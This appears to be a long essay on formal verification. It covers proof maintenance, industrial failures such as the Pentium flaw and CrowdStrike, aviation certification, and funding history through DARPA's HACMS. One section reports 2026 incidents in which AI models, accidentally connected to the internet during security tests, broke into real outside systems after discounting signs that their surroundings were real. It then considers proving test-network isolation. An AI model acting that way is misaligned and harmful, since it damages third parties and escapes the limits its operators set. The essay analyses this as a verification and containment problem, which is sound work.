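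But these networks had random weights, and training creates the kind of special structure that could make a "typical" estimate wrong. The method also needs a precise mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest board games and simulated environments as cases where one exists, but there is none for what people type into a chatbot. And an average over random inputs offers little protection against an attacker who searches for a rare input that causes a failure. This still seems to me the most promising attempt to say something rigorous about the model itself, though it would be a different kind of assurance from formal verification, which covers every input.

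### Getting the knowledge out of the network

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes avoiding the need to verify a trained network by not deploying our most powerful ones. We would instead use them to discover algorithms and knowledge, then have them write what they have learned as ordinary code with a proof. He compares this to a brilliant researcher inventing a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. We wouldn't put the researcher on board to steer, but would ask for the code and verify it.

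The task of finding the largest of four numbers shows the appeal of replacing a network with ordinary code. The compact proofs took a great deal of ingenuity, and they guarantee that a network is right about 95% of the time. A programmer who knows what the network has learned can replace it with one line of code and prove in a few more that the line is always right. The network's lack of structure no longer matters because the proof is about the code.

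The proposal depends on having an exact definition of the task. In the same example, we can write the line and recognise that it is correct because "the largest number" has such a definition. We have no exact definition of recognising pedestrians or answering questions helpfully, so we would have nothing to prove the extracted program against.

Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a system is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge it can put into code. If so, a superintelligent system would be the easiest to replace with code we can trust. He points out that cats can't code at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. A comparison of two species is weak evidence, and people also got better at many things that they still can't explain, such as recognising a face. But the conjecture could be useful even if it holds only for some tasks. Rocket guidance,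 file compression and access control all have specifications, and a program extracted from a network for one of these tasks would be the sort of software that people have verified before.

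## What happens to proofs when the system changes?

A proof covers one version of a program, and most programs keep changing for as long as people use them. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made this central to their case against formal verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They accepted that people could verify small algorithms, whose specifications can stay the same for decades or even centuries. But the specification of a real system may change every day, and it is full of special cases. The payroll of the French national railway, they noted, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They also argued that changing one line of a program can alter its behaviour in places that seem unrelated, so they saw no reason to expect that verifying a modified program would take less work than verifying the original.

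They also argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, reuse it and find its mistakes, while nobody would ever read a program verification. Proof checkers have largely answered this. Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report in *PROMISE* that the seL4 project contains more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems, and nobody has to read all the proofs because Isabelle checks every step. Leslie Lamport, who replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later wrote that it made excellent observations but compared engineers who ignored verification with only the most naive supporters of verification. The objection about change was harder to dismiss, and for a long time there was little evidence either way.

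### What changes to seL4 cost

The seL4 team recorded how much work it took to update the proofs after several kinds of change to the kernel.

| Change | Size of the change | Work to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines a few existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the Haskell prototype and added another 37% | 1.5–2 person-years |
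| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

Reply capabilities are single-use permissions that let a program answer a message it has received. The kernel creates and deletes them as needed, but the existing proofs relied on strict conditions about when it could create or delete a permission. Some of the conditions the new code needed turned out to be false. The team had to change several invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

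Donaldson cites this case as the kind of problem that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis anticipated. They were right that the size of a change is a poor guide to its cost. But reply capabilities took 17% of the original proof effort, and the much larger change in the row above took about 32% of the effort up to that point, so re-verifying was far cheaper than starting again. If the first proof costs C, and each of n later changes costs a share r of that, the total is

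C × (1 + r × n).

Updating the proof for reply capabilities took 17% of the effort of the original proof (r = 0.17), so six such changes would take about as much effort as the original. That is practical for a kernel that changes fundamentally once every few years, but not for a program that changes that much every month.

A developer wrote on seL4's mailing list that the team had updated and extended the proofs continually since 2009. The verified code had not needed the bug fixes that most software needs. But anyone who wanted a verified feature the team had not planned would have to pay for it, and the developer called predicting the cost "a bit of a black art".

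### Edits that broke Dafny proofs

The seL4 proofs broke because of relevant changes to the kernel. At Amazon, proofs also broke after irrelevant edits. SMT solvers rely on rules of thumb, so even reordering two statements can make a solver time out. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) attributes the problem to relying too much on automation.

The team behind Amazon's authorization engine found that most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. In *Proof, but at What Cost?* (2022), a talk at the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference, Robin Salkeld of Amazon called this instability by far the biggest threat to Dafny's adoption. A small bug fix could turn into a week of repairing proofs about code the engineer had never seen. Some engineers also began to doubt that the proofs had ever been sound. Upgrading the solver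 doesn't reliably help. *Mariposa* (2023) measured instability across several projects and found that some got worse after an upgrade.

Chakarov and colleagues reduced the problem with ordinary engineering discipline. They ran the solver on each proof with several random starting values and calculated

brittleness = (standard deviation of the solver's effort) / (average effort).

A high value meant that the proof was likely to break soon, and the team blocked edits that made the proofs much less stable. The team also had to do some of the work that automation had at first saved, rewriting the worst proofs so that the solver was given only the definitions it needed. In the module that handles text, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100 but cut the solver's effort on the brittle parts by a factor of about 100. Across the project, the number of brittle proof obligations fell from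 41 to 4.

The proofs also made some changes safer. While the new engine ran silently beside the old one, the team repeatedly made it faster and proved each faster version against the same specification. None of these optimizations caused a wrong result.

### Interfaces that stayed the same

An optimization is a convenient change because the specification stays the same. When engineers speed up the Poly1305 code in HACL*, they have to prove that the new code meets the same six-line definition of the arithmetic, which is still what users want. Even if the old proof breaks, the theorem is still worth proving.

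Instruction sets, programming languages and network protocols can stay stable for decades because so many people depend on them. A chip maker that changed the meaning of an existing instruction would break its customers' programs, and a browser that altered an encryption protocol on its own could no longer talk to websites. Committees therefore usually add features and leave the old ones alone. In the 1990s, AMD's engineers verified that the K5 processor's divider followed a rounding rule. The K5 is long obsolete, but dividers in new chips still have to follow the same rule.

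This made the proofs worth the effort because the specification stayed useful for many years and many products could use the same verified component, as Firefox and the Linux kernel do with Everest's cryptography. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) reports that verification works best on self-contained components such as parsers, protocol engines and cryptographic systems, many of which implement public standards. Chakarov and colleagues observe that most comparable projects verified a published standard.

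### What survives when a network is retrained

Developers of large language models typically replace their leading models within months. They also fine-tune existing models by training them further on new examples, which can change every weight. A model's interface is also much looser than an instruction set, because users can type anything and companies keep connecting models to new tools. For instance, once a company lets its office agent publish files, a rule limiting who may receive messages is no longer enough to keep customer records from leaking.

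The two-unit network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows what retraining does to a proof. With x between −1 and 1, straight-line bounds were enough to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Now suppose that retraining changes one weight, so that y = 1.2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The same lines give

y ≤ 1.2 × (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.6 + 0.1x,

which reaches 0.7 when x is 1, so the old argument fails. The property is still true, since y never exceeds 0.2. We can prove it by considering negative and non-negative x separately, just as we could for the original network. The division into cases survives, and only the arithmetic within each case has to be redone.

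Some tools use this fact. IVAN, which Shubham Ugare and colleagues presented in 2023, saves the case splits that settled a property for the old network, discards those that helped little, and starts from the rest when it verifies the new one. For image classifiers, this was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch, and for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks it was 3.8 times as fast. But the changes to the networks were small, such as storing the weights less precisely.

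A result can even survive without any new verification if it had room to spare. Suppose a proof shows that the right answer's score beats every other score by at least m for all inputs in some region. If retraining moves no score by more than δ in that region, the answer stays the same as long as

2δ < m.

The hard part is showing that δ is small. If a unit has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and each of its weights changes by only 0.001, its output can move by as much as 10, and later layers can amplify the difference. As with the noise in the compact proofs, we can't assume that these changes cancel out. Developers also want fine-tuning to change some of the model's answers.

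Proofs based on an understanding of the network may transfer better. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points, and the same proof strategies worked for all of them. But those networks had all learned the same simple method for the same task, so reusing proof strategies across them is much easier than adapting proofs to a language model as it acquires new abilities.

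For small networks, retraining isn't a serious obstacle. The verifiers are automatic, so a company that retrains a collision-avoidance network can run the old list of properties again overnight, with hardly any human work. Proofs about the software around a model can survive retraining completely. We could write the goal of Donaldson's Keystone project, for example, as

for all weights w and all texts c: server(w, c) = transformer(w, c).

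Because this proof covers all weights, it still holds for a retrained model of the same design. If the developers change the design, they need to repair the proof, but the proof is about ordinary code.

### Language models that repair proofs

Repairing such proofs is getting easier. Donaldson points to growing evidence that language models are good at these repairs, and says that if they can keep proofs up to date as code changes, the 1979 argument will be much weaker. He also expects language models to help with brittle solver proofs, because an agent can keep adjusting settings and hints until a proof works again.

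Many proofs that break when a program changes are simple to repair. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) rewrote short Lean programs, confirmed in Lean that the results were unchanged, and checked whether the old proofs still worked. When they moved part of a function's code into a new helper function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, along with 13–27% of proofs by three specialized models. Nearly all the human proofs began by replacing the function's name with its definition, which was now often just a call to the helper. Where it applied, a preset edit to a single name, which requires no language model, fixed 51 of 54 broken human proofs and 58 of 85 broken model proofs.

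A harder test is a change that makes a central assumption false, as reply capabilities did in seL4. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes one in a verified garbage collector, a component that frees memory a program no longer needs. CertiGC sorts data by age and can collect a younger group without searching the older ones. Its original proof assumed that older items never point to younger ones, which was true because programs could not alter data after creating it. Wang wanted to allow alterations. An old item might then hold the only pointer to a young one, and the collector could free the young item while the program still needed it. The new collector therefore keeps lists of such pointers, and its proof needed a weaker invariant:

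for every pointer from an older item to a younger one: its location is on the list for the younger item's group.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed this invariant and helped repair the proofs, and Rocq checked the results. Wang had to judge whether the theorem still stated the intended property. Keeping the old assumption would have made the proof easier, but the theorem would not have covered the programs that the new feature was for. After Rocq had accepted the main theorem, an audit found the old assumption still in part of the specification, and it was removed.

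Wang didn't measure how much time Codex saved, and people had already done much of the groundwork, so we can't compare this with seL4's person-year. Ahn and colleagues report that language models often proved fewer than 30% of mid-level lemmas in large verified systems, but that figure is for writing proofs rather than updating them, and their own tests used models as old as GPT-3.5. For ordinary code, the 1979 objection is probably much weaker now, because language models lower r, the share of the original work that each change requires. People still have to decide what the new specification should be, and for a payroll system with thousands of special cases that could remain most of the work.

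This progress doesn't carry over to the trained model. Wang knew what had changed in the garbage collector, why it had changed and which assumption it broke, and much of the earlier proof still applied. After retraining, developers have billions of slightly different weights and no stated reason for any of them. The property they verified may also no longer be true. If a proof about code fails because of a bug, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone, but developers whose network violates a property usually have to retrain it, which changes the weights again, and then repeat the verification.

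We don't yet have a useful proof to repair for a large language model, because nobody has the explanation of the model that such a proof would need. If an AI could work out what each new version has learned and build a proof from that, frequent retraining would matter much less.

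## Did costly failures bring about adoption, and will AI failures do so?

A small core, a precise specification and a stable interface all depend on how people design a system. The remaining condition, a high cost of failure, can change within weeks, because a company learns from a disaster what a bug can cost. If companies pay for proofs because of disasters, a bad enough AI accident might have the same effect. The best-known example supporting this idea is a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor.

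### The Pentium division flaw

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division. Like long division on paper, it finds the answer a digit at a time, but it works in base 4 and looks up each digit in a table. The digits can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If one digit is slightly too high, a negative digit in the next step corrects it, so the table needs only rough values of the remainder p and the divisor d. After choosing a digit q, the processor computes the next remainder,

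p′ = 4 × (p − q × d).

The method works as long as p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Any digit within 2/3 of p/d keeps it there, since 4 × 2/3 = 8/3. But if p/d is 2.5 and the table gives 0 instead of 2, p′/d is 4 × 2.5 = 10, and no later digit can correct the error.

Five of the table's 2,048 entries contained 0 where they should have contained 2. Intel blamed a faulty script, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from photographs of the chip, traces the error to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of which never affect a result.

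Intel's testers noticed the Pentium's division flaw in May 1994. It affected about one in nine billion values, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, found that three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel's support staff dismissed his report, so he emailed a dozen magazines and individuals. Intel then offered new chips only to customers who could convince an engineer that they needed the accuracy, which infuriated the rest. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. Much of that loss came from how Intel treated its customers, and a prompt offer to replace the chips in October might have cost far less.

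Attempting a proof would have exposed the flaw, because the limits on p/d are an invariant and the proof that every table entry preserves it would have failed at the missing entries. Hand-written tests were much less likely to find the missing entries, because an engineer who believes the processor never reaches an entry has no reason to test it.

### What Intel and its rivals verified next

Intel had funded academic research on verifying circuits since 1990, according to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016). In early 1995, soon after the recall, it formed a research group for formal verification. By 1998 the group had verified the whole floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, and product teams have used the technique since 1999.

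It took several years partly because the tools weren't ready. Model checkers of the time represented a circuit's logic as a type of graph. Bryant (1996) explained in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* that for multipliers and dividers, these graphs grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. In *Word level model checking*, Clarke, Khaira and Zhao (1996) worked on a representation better suited to arithmetic. Intel eventually used automatic tools to check small blocks of a circuit and a proof assistant to combine the results.

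AMD had a technical reason for its proof about the K5 divider, though the proof also looks like a response to its rival's embarrassment. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, explain that the K5's method broke the assumptions of standard division theory, so it was unclear whether the method rounded correctly. Russinoff, in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*, reports that a similar analysis of the K5's square roots led AMD to change the chip's internal program. IBM's engineers also verified floating-point algorithms.

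Intel went further with the Core i7. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes using proof as the main check on the part of the processor that does the calculating, which handles more than 2,700 internal instructions. The team dropped most of the usual testing of that part. The work took about 20 person-years, and the team was about the size of a testing team or slightly larger. Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any comparable part of the processor. One got through because a specification was incomplete, another was in logic that the team had not yet verified, and the third was an error in a protocol that the design followed correctly.

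Testing was unlikely to match this. A single instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2^160 possible combinations, and the simulated processor ran at two or three cycles per second. All the simulation done on a large server farm before manufacture covered only as many cycles as the real chip runs in a few minutes.

O'Leary cites a 2003 estimate that another flaw like the Pentium's could cost Intel $12 billion. If a person-year costs $300,000, a proof that takes 20 person-years costs $6 million, and it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss by one in 2,000. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that verifying this part had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

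But the recall did not make the rest of the chip easier to specify. O'Leary says that engineers can write clear specifications for arithmetic, while the intended behaviour of other parts is described in English text, tables and diagrams. Intel relied more on tools that search for bugs in those parts.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Bernardi and colleagues put the loss at $370 million. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traces the breakup to guidance software reused from Ariane 4. A function that served no purpose on the new rocket kept running after lift-off and tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer format too small to hold it. This made the guidance computer fail. Its backup ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer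 then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such a failure. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these could not get too large. That was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The missing requirement was

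for every trajectory that Ariane 5 may fly: −32,768 ≤ h ≤ 32,767,

where h is the number to convert. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the specification. A proof that used Ariane 4's trajectory would have succeeded, and the rocket would still have been lost. This is one reason people disagree about whether to call the accident a software failure. *The Ariane 5 Failure* sides with Gérard Le Lann, who considers it a failure of systems engineering.

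The inquiry board recommended mostly better tests, reviews and backups, but a limited type of proof also followed. Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues report in *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* that the French research institute INRIA had built a tool around 1993 to detect errors such as overflows and division by zero. Developers scaled it up for Ariane 5's code, the company PolySpace turned it into a product, and the rocket's manufacturer began using it on all its critical software. The manufacturer also planned to use it on the safety software of a cargo spacecraft, but gave up because of false alarms about floating-point calculations. Astrée, the tool that had checked the Airbus A340, later analysed a version of that software and produced no false alarms after engineers supplied some extra facts.

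### Heartbleed and CrowdStrike

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a bug in OpenSSL, the library that secured much of the web. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim that it was long, and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it also returned whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and keys.

The damage was large but hard to add up. SiliconANGLE's *Heartbleed is a Walletbleed, too* (2014) estimated that replacing security certificates cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, and that staff time cost more. OpenSSL's few developers bore hardly any of this. The security expert Chris Wysopal, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*, saw a free-rider problem, because companies that depended on open-source software paid little towards it. Technology companies then set up a fund for open-source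 projects, and the fund had raised $5.4 million when eWEEK reported on it the following month.

OpenSSL's developers responded to Heartbleed with better testing. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) found that a month after Heartbleed, the project's records mentioned a bug-finding tool for the first time in more than five years. The project also adopted fuzzing and continuous integration, and had an outside audit. Other teams produced the proofs. Amazon wrote its own, much smaller library, s2n, and verified parts of it, and Project Everest produced verified cryptography for Firefox and Linux. Heartbleed probably increased the demand for both, but neither group was fixing its own mistake.

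In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Bernardi and colleagues put the cost at $8 billion, about 17 times that of the Pentium recall. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, the update made a program read a 21st input when it had only 20. Because the program ran inside the Windows kernel, the whole machine crashed. Microsoft had certified the program but did not certify the update, because it was a data file that the program interpreted.

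"Never read past the end of a list" is among the easiest properties to specify, and tools to prove it had existed for two decades. CrowdStrike announced an extra check, more tests, outside reviews and gradual releases rather than proofs. These measures were sensible and quick to introduce. Most of the $8 billion in losses fell on its customers, so the company had less reason than Intel to pay for proofs.

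### What made the difference

| | Pentium | Ariane 5 | Heartbleed | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore most of the loss? | Intel | The launcher programme | OpenSSL's users | CrowdStrike's customers |
| One identifiable defect? | Yes | Yes, plus a missing requirement | Yes | Yes |
| Could a proof have excluded it? | Yes | Only with the right trajectory | Yes | Yes |
| Were tools ready? | Partly | Partly | For small libraries | Yes |
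| Who demanded change? | IBM and other buyers | An inquiry board | Companies that used OpenSSL | Customers and politicians |
| What did the maker do? | Verified arithmetic units | Checked code for run-time errors | Fuzzing, audits | Tests, gradual releases |

All four failures had an identifiable defect that a proof of some kind could have excluded, so these features don't explain why the responses differed, though they may still be necessary for a failure to lead to adoption. Bernardi and colleagues list the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people and cost $20 billion. The flight-control system relied on a single sensor, and its software did roughly what the designers had specified. A proof would have shown that the software matched a dangerous design. Boeing responded by using two sensors and changing pilot training.

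The clearest difference in the table is who bore the loss. If a maker bears only a share s of the loss, the rule that the expected loss p × L must exceed the proof's cost C becomes

p × s × L > C.

For Intel s was close to 1, and for OpenSSL's developers it was almost 0.

The difficulty of repair may matter as much. Harrison's *Floating-point verification* gives three reasons why formal verification spread further in hardware than in software: hardware designs are more modular, more of the proofs are automatic, and engineers often cannot patch a faulty chip. OpenSSL's developers and CrowdStrike corrected their code within hours or days, while Intel had to replace chips and the rocket was destroyed. In these four cases, the makers that couldn't repair their product with a patch also bore the damage, so we can't tell which factor mattered more.

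Expected losses can be enough to bring about adoption without a disaster. The software for Paris's first driverless metro line was verified because the operator wanted assurance before removing the drivers, and Amazon verified its authorization engine partly to change it faster. Bernardi and colleagues also describe a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed. Amazon's engineers found it with formal methods before it caused a public failure. A disaster mainly raises a company's estimate of p or L, and it leads to proof soonest where researchers already have tools, as they did at Intel and INRIA.

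### Certification in aviation

Regulators can require companies to take account of losses that would fall on other people. An airliner cannot carry passengers until an authority accepts the evidence for its software. The main international standard, DO-178, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. For a long time, manufacturers met those objectives mostly through reviews and tests, and an earlier survey cited by Huang and colleagues found regulators sceptical of proof. The 2011 revision, DO-178C, added a supplement called DO-333, which lets a manufacturer replace some tests with formal analysis if it shows that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold.

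The standard thus permits proof without requiring it, but a manufacturer that has to produce expensive evidence anyway can save money by replacing tests with a proof.

Learned components fit this system poorly. DO-178C requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that tests exercise that code. A test may run every line of a neural network's software but reveal very little about its weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance therefore calls for developers to define the component's operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and measure how well the network performs on new data and how stable its answers are. Developers can use formal methods for some of this, particularly to check robustness.

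The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and whose training stops before they enter service. Following it doesn't guarantee approval. A small network like those in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system could plausibly meet these demands, with proofs as part of the evidence. A general-purpose language model would struggle at the first step, because nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it.

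### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

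A proof could have excluded the connection. The requirement is roughly that

for every connection the test environment can open: its destination is inside the test network.

This is an ordinary property of networks and software. The proof would have to cover each test's actual configuration, because verified software with the wrong settings would still have let the models out. But no available proof could have ensured that the models would recognise a real system and stop, because that depends on their weights and on a notion of good judgement that nobody has formalised.

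Waymo's driverless cars show a similar division. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Engineers could prove that a car never plans a route through a section its software has marked as closed. But learned components have to recognise the closure from cones, signs and parked police cars, which is as hard to specify as recognising a pedestrian. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). A recall puts the cost on the maker, as Intel's did, but Waymo runs its own fleet and can often correct a fault with new software, which is much cheaper than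 replacing a chip.

The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The commission enforces consumer-protection law and can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company could use a proof to support a narrow promise, for example that its servers never show one customer's files to another. It could not prove a general claim that its assistant is safe, and its lawyers might advise it to stop making that claim.

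### Verification, or testing and bans?

There is a reasonable case that failures like these will lead to more verification. Anthropic owned the tests and Waymo owned the cars, so neither company can easily blame a customer. A leak through a misconfigured network has a precise cause and a fix that can be proved correct. Intel formed its group soon after the recall, before the tools could verify a whole divider, and AI companies are starting with better tools. Governments have also shown interest. A White House report quoted by Bernardi and colleagues says formal methods can "eliminate, not just mitigate, entire bug classes".

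AI failures seem more likely to lead to responses other than formal verification, at least for the models themselves. Intel needed about three years to verify one floating-point unit, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. California, by contrast, could bar cars from freeways at once. AI companies can also respond to most failures by adding a filter, retraining the model or restricting access, as CrowdStrike responded to its failure with checks and slower releases. Waymo defends its record by reporting 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That is a form of testing, and for a car it may be more relevant than any theorem available today.

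Even the Pentium flaw led some researchers to favour monitoring. *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building checkers into hardware and software to test results as a system runs. A divider could multiply its answer by the divisor and compare the product with the original number. This works well when checking an answer is easier than finding it, which may not be true of medical advice, for example.

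AI failures are therefore more likely to lead to proofs about the networks, permissions and servers around a model than about the model itself, and even there much will depend on who pays for the damage. Intel gave in a week after IBM stopped shipping Intel's chips. A large bank or hospital group could put similar pressure on AI companies, even before a disaster, by refusing to use AI agents without proof that they are isolated.

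## Who paid for the landmark projects, and who pays now?

In the 1980s, the US government told computer makers what kind of proof it wanted and waited for them to build systems that had it. A bank that refused to use unverified AI agents would be trying the same thing on a small scale.

### The Orange Book

The US military took up formal verification because it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. From the 1970s, its research agencies and the National Security Agency paid for several early provers and secure operating systems. Some of that money led to tools that were later used for very different purposes. DARPA and the Navy's research office helped fund a prover by Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore. Moore's team later used that prover's successor, ACL2, on AMD's divider.

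In 1983 the Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which everyone called the Orange Book after its cover. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, describes it as a distillation of what many researchers considered the soundest proven practices for protecting sensitive data on shared computers. It had seven classes, and A1 was the highest. An A1 system offered the same protections as one in the class below, but its maker had to supply much stronger evidence:

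- a mathematical model of the security policy, with a proof that the model was consistent
- a formal specification of the system's top-level design
- an argument that the design obeyed the model, using formal proof where the tools allowed it.

A1 allowed the link from the design to the code to be informal, so it required less than the seL4 team later delivered. Meeting it was still at the limit of what people could do at the time.

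The Orange Book also shifted development costs to computer makers. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how US strategy moved from funding research and secure systems to evaluating commercial products. Computer makers would pay to develop these products in the hope that government agencies would buy them.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, took the offer seriously. Lipner led its VAX security kernel project. The kernel let several virtual machines run on one VAX computer and kept their data apart. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the team aimed for A1 while preserving the standard interfaces of Digital's operating systems, so that customers could keep using their existing programs. The kernel worked, but Digital cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few buyers.

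If the extra assurance costs F and N customers buy the product, each has to pay at least F/N more to cover it. With F at $20 million (an invented figure), that is $200 for each of 100,000 customers but $200,000 for each of 100. Most agencies didn't need A1. A 1987 federal policy set them a target of only C2, four classes lower, within five years, and C2 required no proofs. By the early 1990s, US export rules also listed systems as secure as this one among munitions, which would have limited foreign sales. Only a few products ever reached A1.

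### Australia, France and the National Science Foundation

The next landmark projects could start without first finding customers. The seL4 team worked at NICTA, a research centre that Australia's federal government set up in 2002 and funded together with several states. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel and eleven proving it correct. The team spent another nine improving its proof tools. At $300,000 per person-year, the whole effort would cost about $6.6 million.

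INRIA, France's national institute for computer science, developed CompCert with grants from the French national research agency. Fisher and colleagues estimate that the compiler and its proof took three person-years, far less than seL4. They suggest this is because it is easier to state what a correct compiler does, and because a compiler consists of separate passes, each with its own proof. But the estimate excludes work on the proof assistant, Rocq, which INRIA researchers had started in 1984, about two decades before CompCert.

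In the United States, the National Science Foundation gave $10 million over five years to DeepSpec, a project that began in 2016 at Princeton, Yale, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. It aimed to make verified components fit together, so that a proof about a program could rely on proofs about its compiler, operating system and processor. It also ran summer schools. Like the other two projects, it produced things that many people needed but that were hard to sell.

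Public funders can lose interest too. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, took over the seL4 group when NICTA closed, then stopped supporting it in 2021 as it moved its resources towards AI. The group survived at the University of New South Wales with money from other sources.

### HACMS

By 2012 there was enough verified software to build on. Fisher and colleagues, who managed DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), say that seL4 and CompCert were crucial to the agency's decision to fund it. HACMS would test whether verified software like this could protect real vehicles from hackers.

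DARPA gave HACMS $8.3 million in the 2012 fiscal year and $16.1 million in 2013, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013). The 2015 edition adds $23.9 million for 2014 and a planned $24.0 million for 2015, bringing the four-year total to about $72 million. DARPA also requested $34.5 million for 2016, so the full total was probably above $100 million, more than ten times the estimated cost of seL4. Most of the money was spent on turning verified parts into working vehicles.

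The programme hired professional attackers, the Red Team, and first gave them six weeks to attack four unmodified vehicles, with access to the source code and documentation. They found significant vulnerabilities in all four. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it stop accepting its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. They also compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

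Researchers then rebuilt the vehicles in three phases of 18 months, and the Red Team attacked again after each one. The quadcopter came first because its design was open to everybody. In the first phase, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors and that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that

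for every valid message m that reaches the quadcopter: the motor controller eventually acts on m.

This does not cover messages that never arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio. After another six weeks with access to all the code, the Red Team had not broken in.

In the second phase, the researchers added seL4 to both aircraft and put the camera software in a separate Linux partition. The Red Team started with full control of Linux and wrecked the camera software, but could not escape the partition or disturb the flight. Meanwhile, Boeing's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

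In the best-known test, in February 2017, the Little Bird flew itself around hills in Arizona with a pilot on board during two cyberattacks, one from rogue camera software and one from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The seL4 team's article, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. Boeing's engineers, rather than verification researchers, had done most of the rebuilding.

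The proofs covered the parts of these aircraft very unevenly.

| Part | What the researchers established |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Correct C code, and isolation between components |
| Kernel set-up and links between components | Proofs for the planned set-up and for one type of link |
| Communication, cryptography and mission software | No memory errors, because the programming language rules them out; correct behaviour not proved |
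| Geofence (keeps the aircraft inside a set area) and landing detection | Correct behaviour |
| Networking software | Nothing formal; encryption limits the damage from a break-in |
| Camera software and Linux | Nothing; isolated from everything else |
| Security of the whole aircraft | An informal argument based on the parts |

DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, states that the system has "yet to be successfully hacked". The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The attackers got one aircraft to violate its geofence, and could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Draper Laboratory classes both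 as weak specifications, so they belong to the world gap. Other weaknesses were in communications security, much of which the programme had excluded, and in tools that non-experts misused because they overestimated what the guarantees covered.

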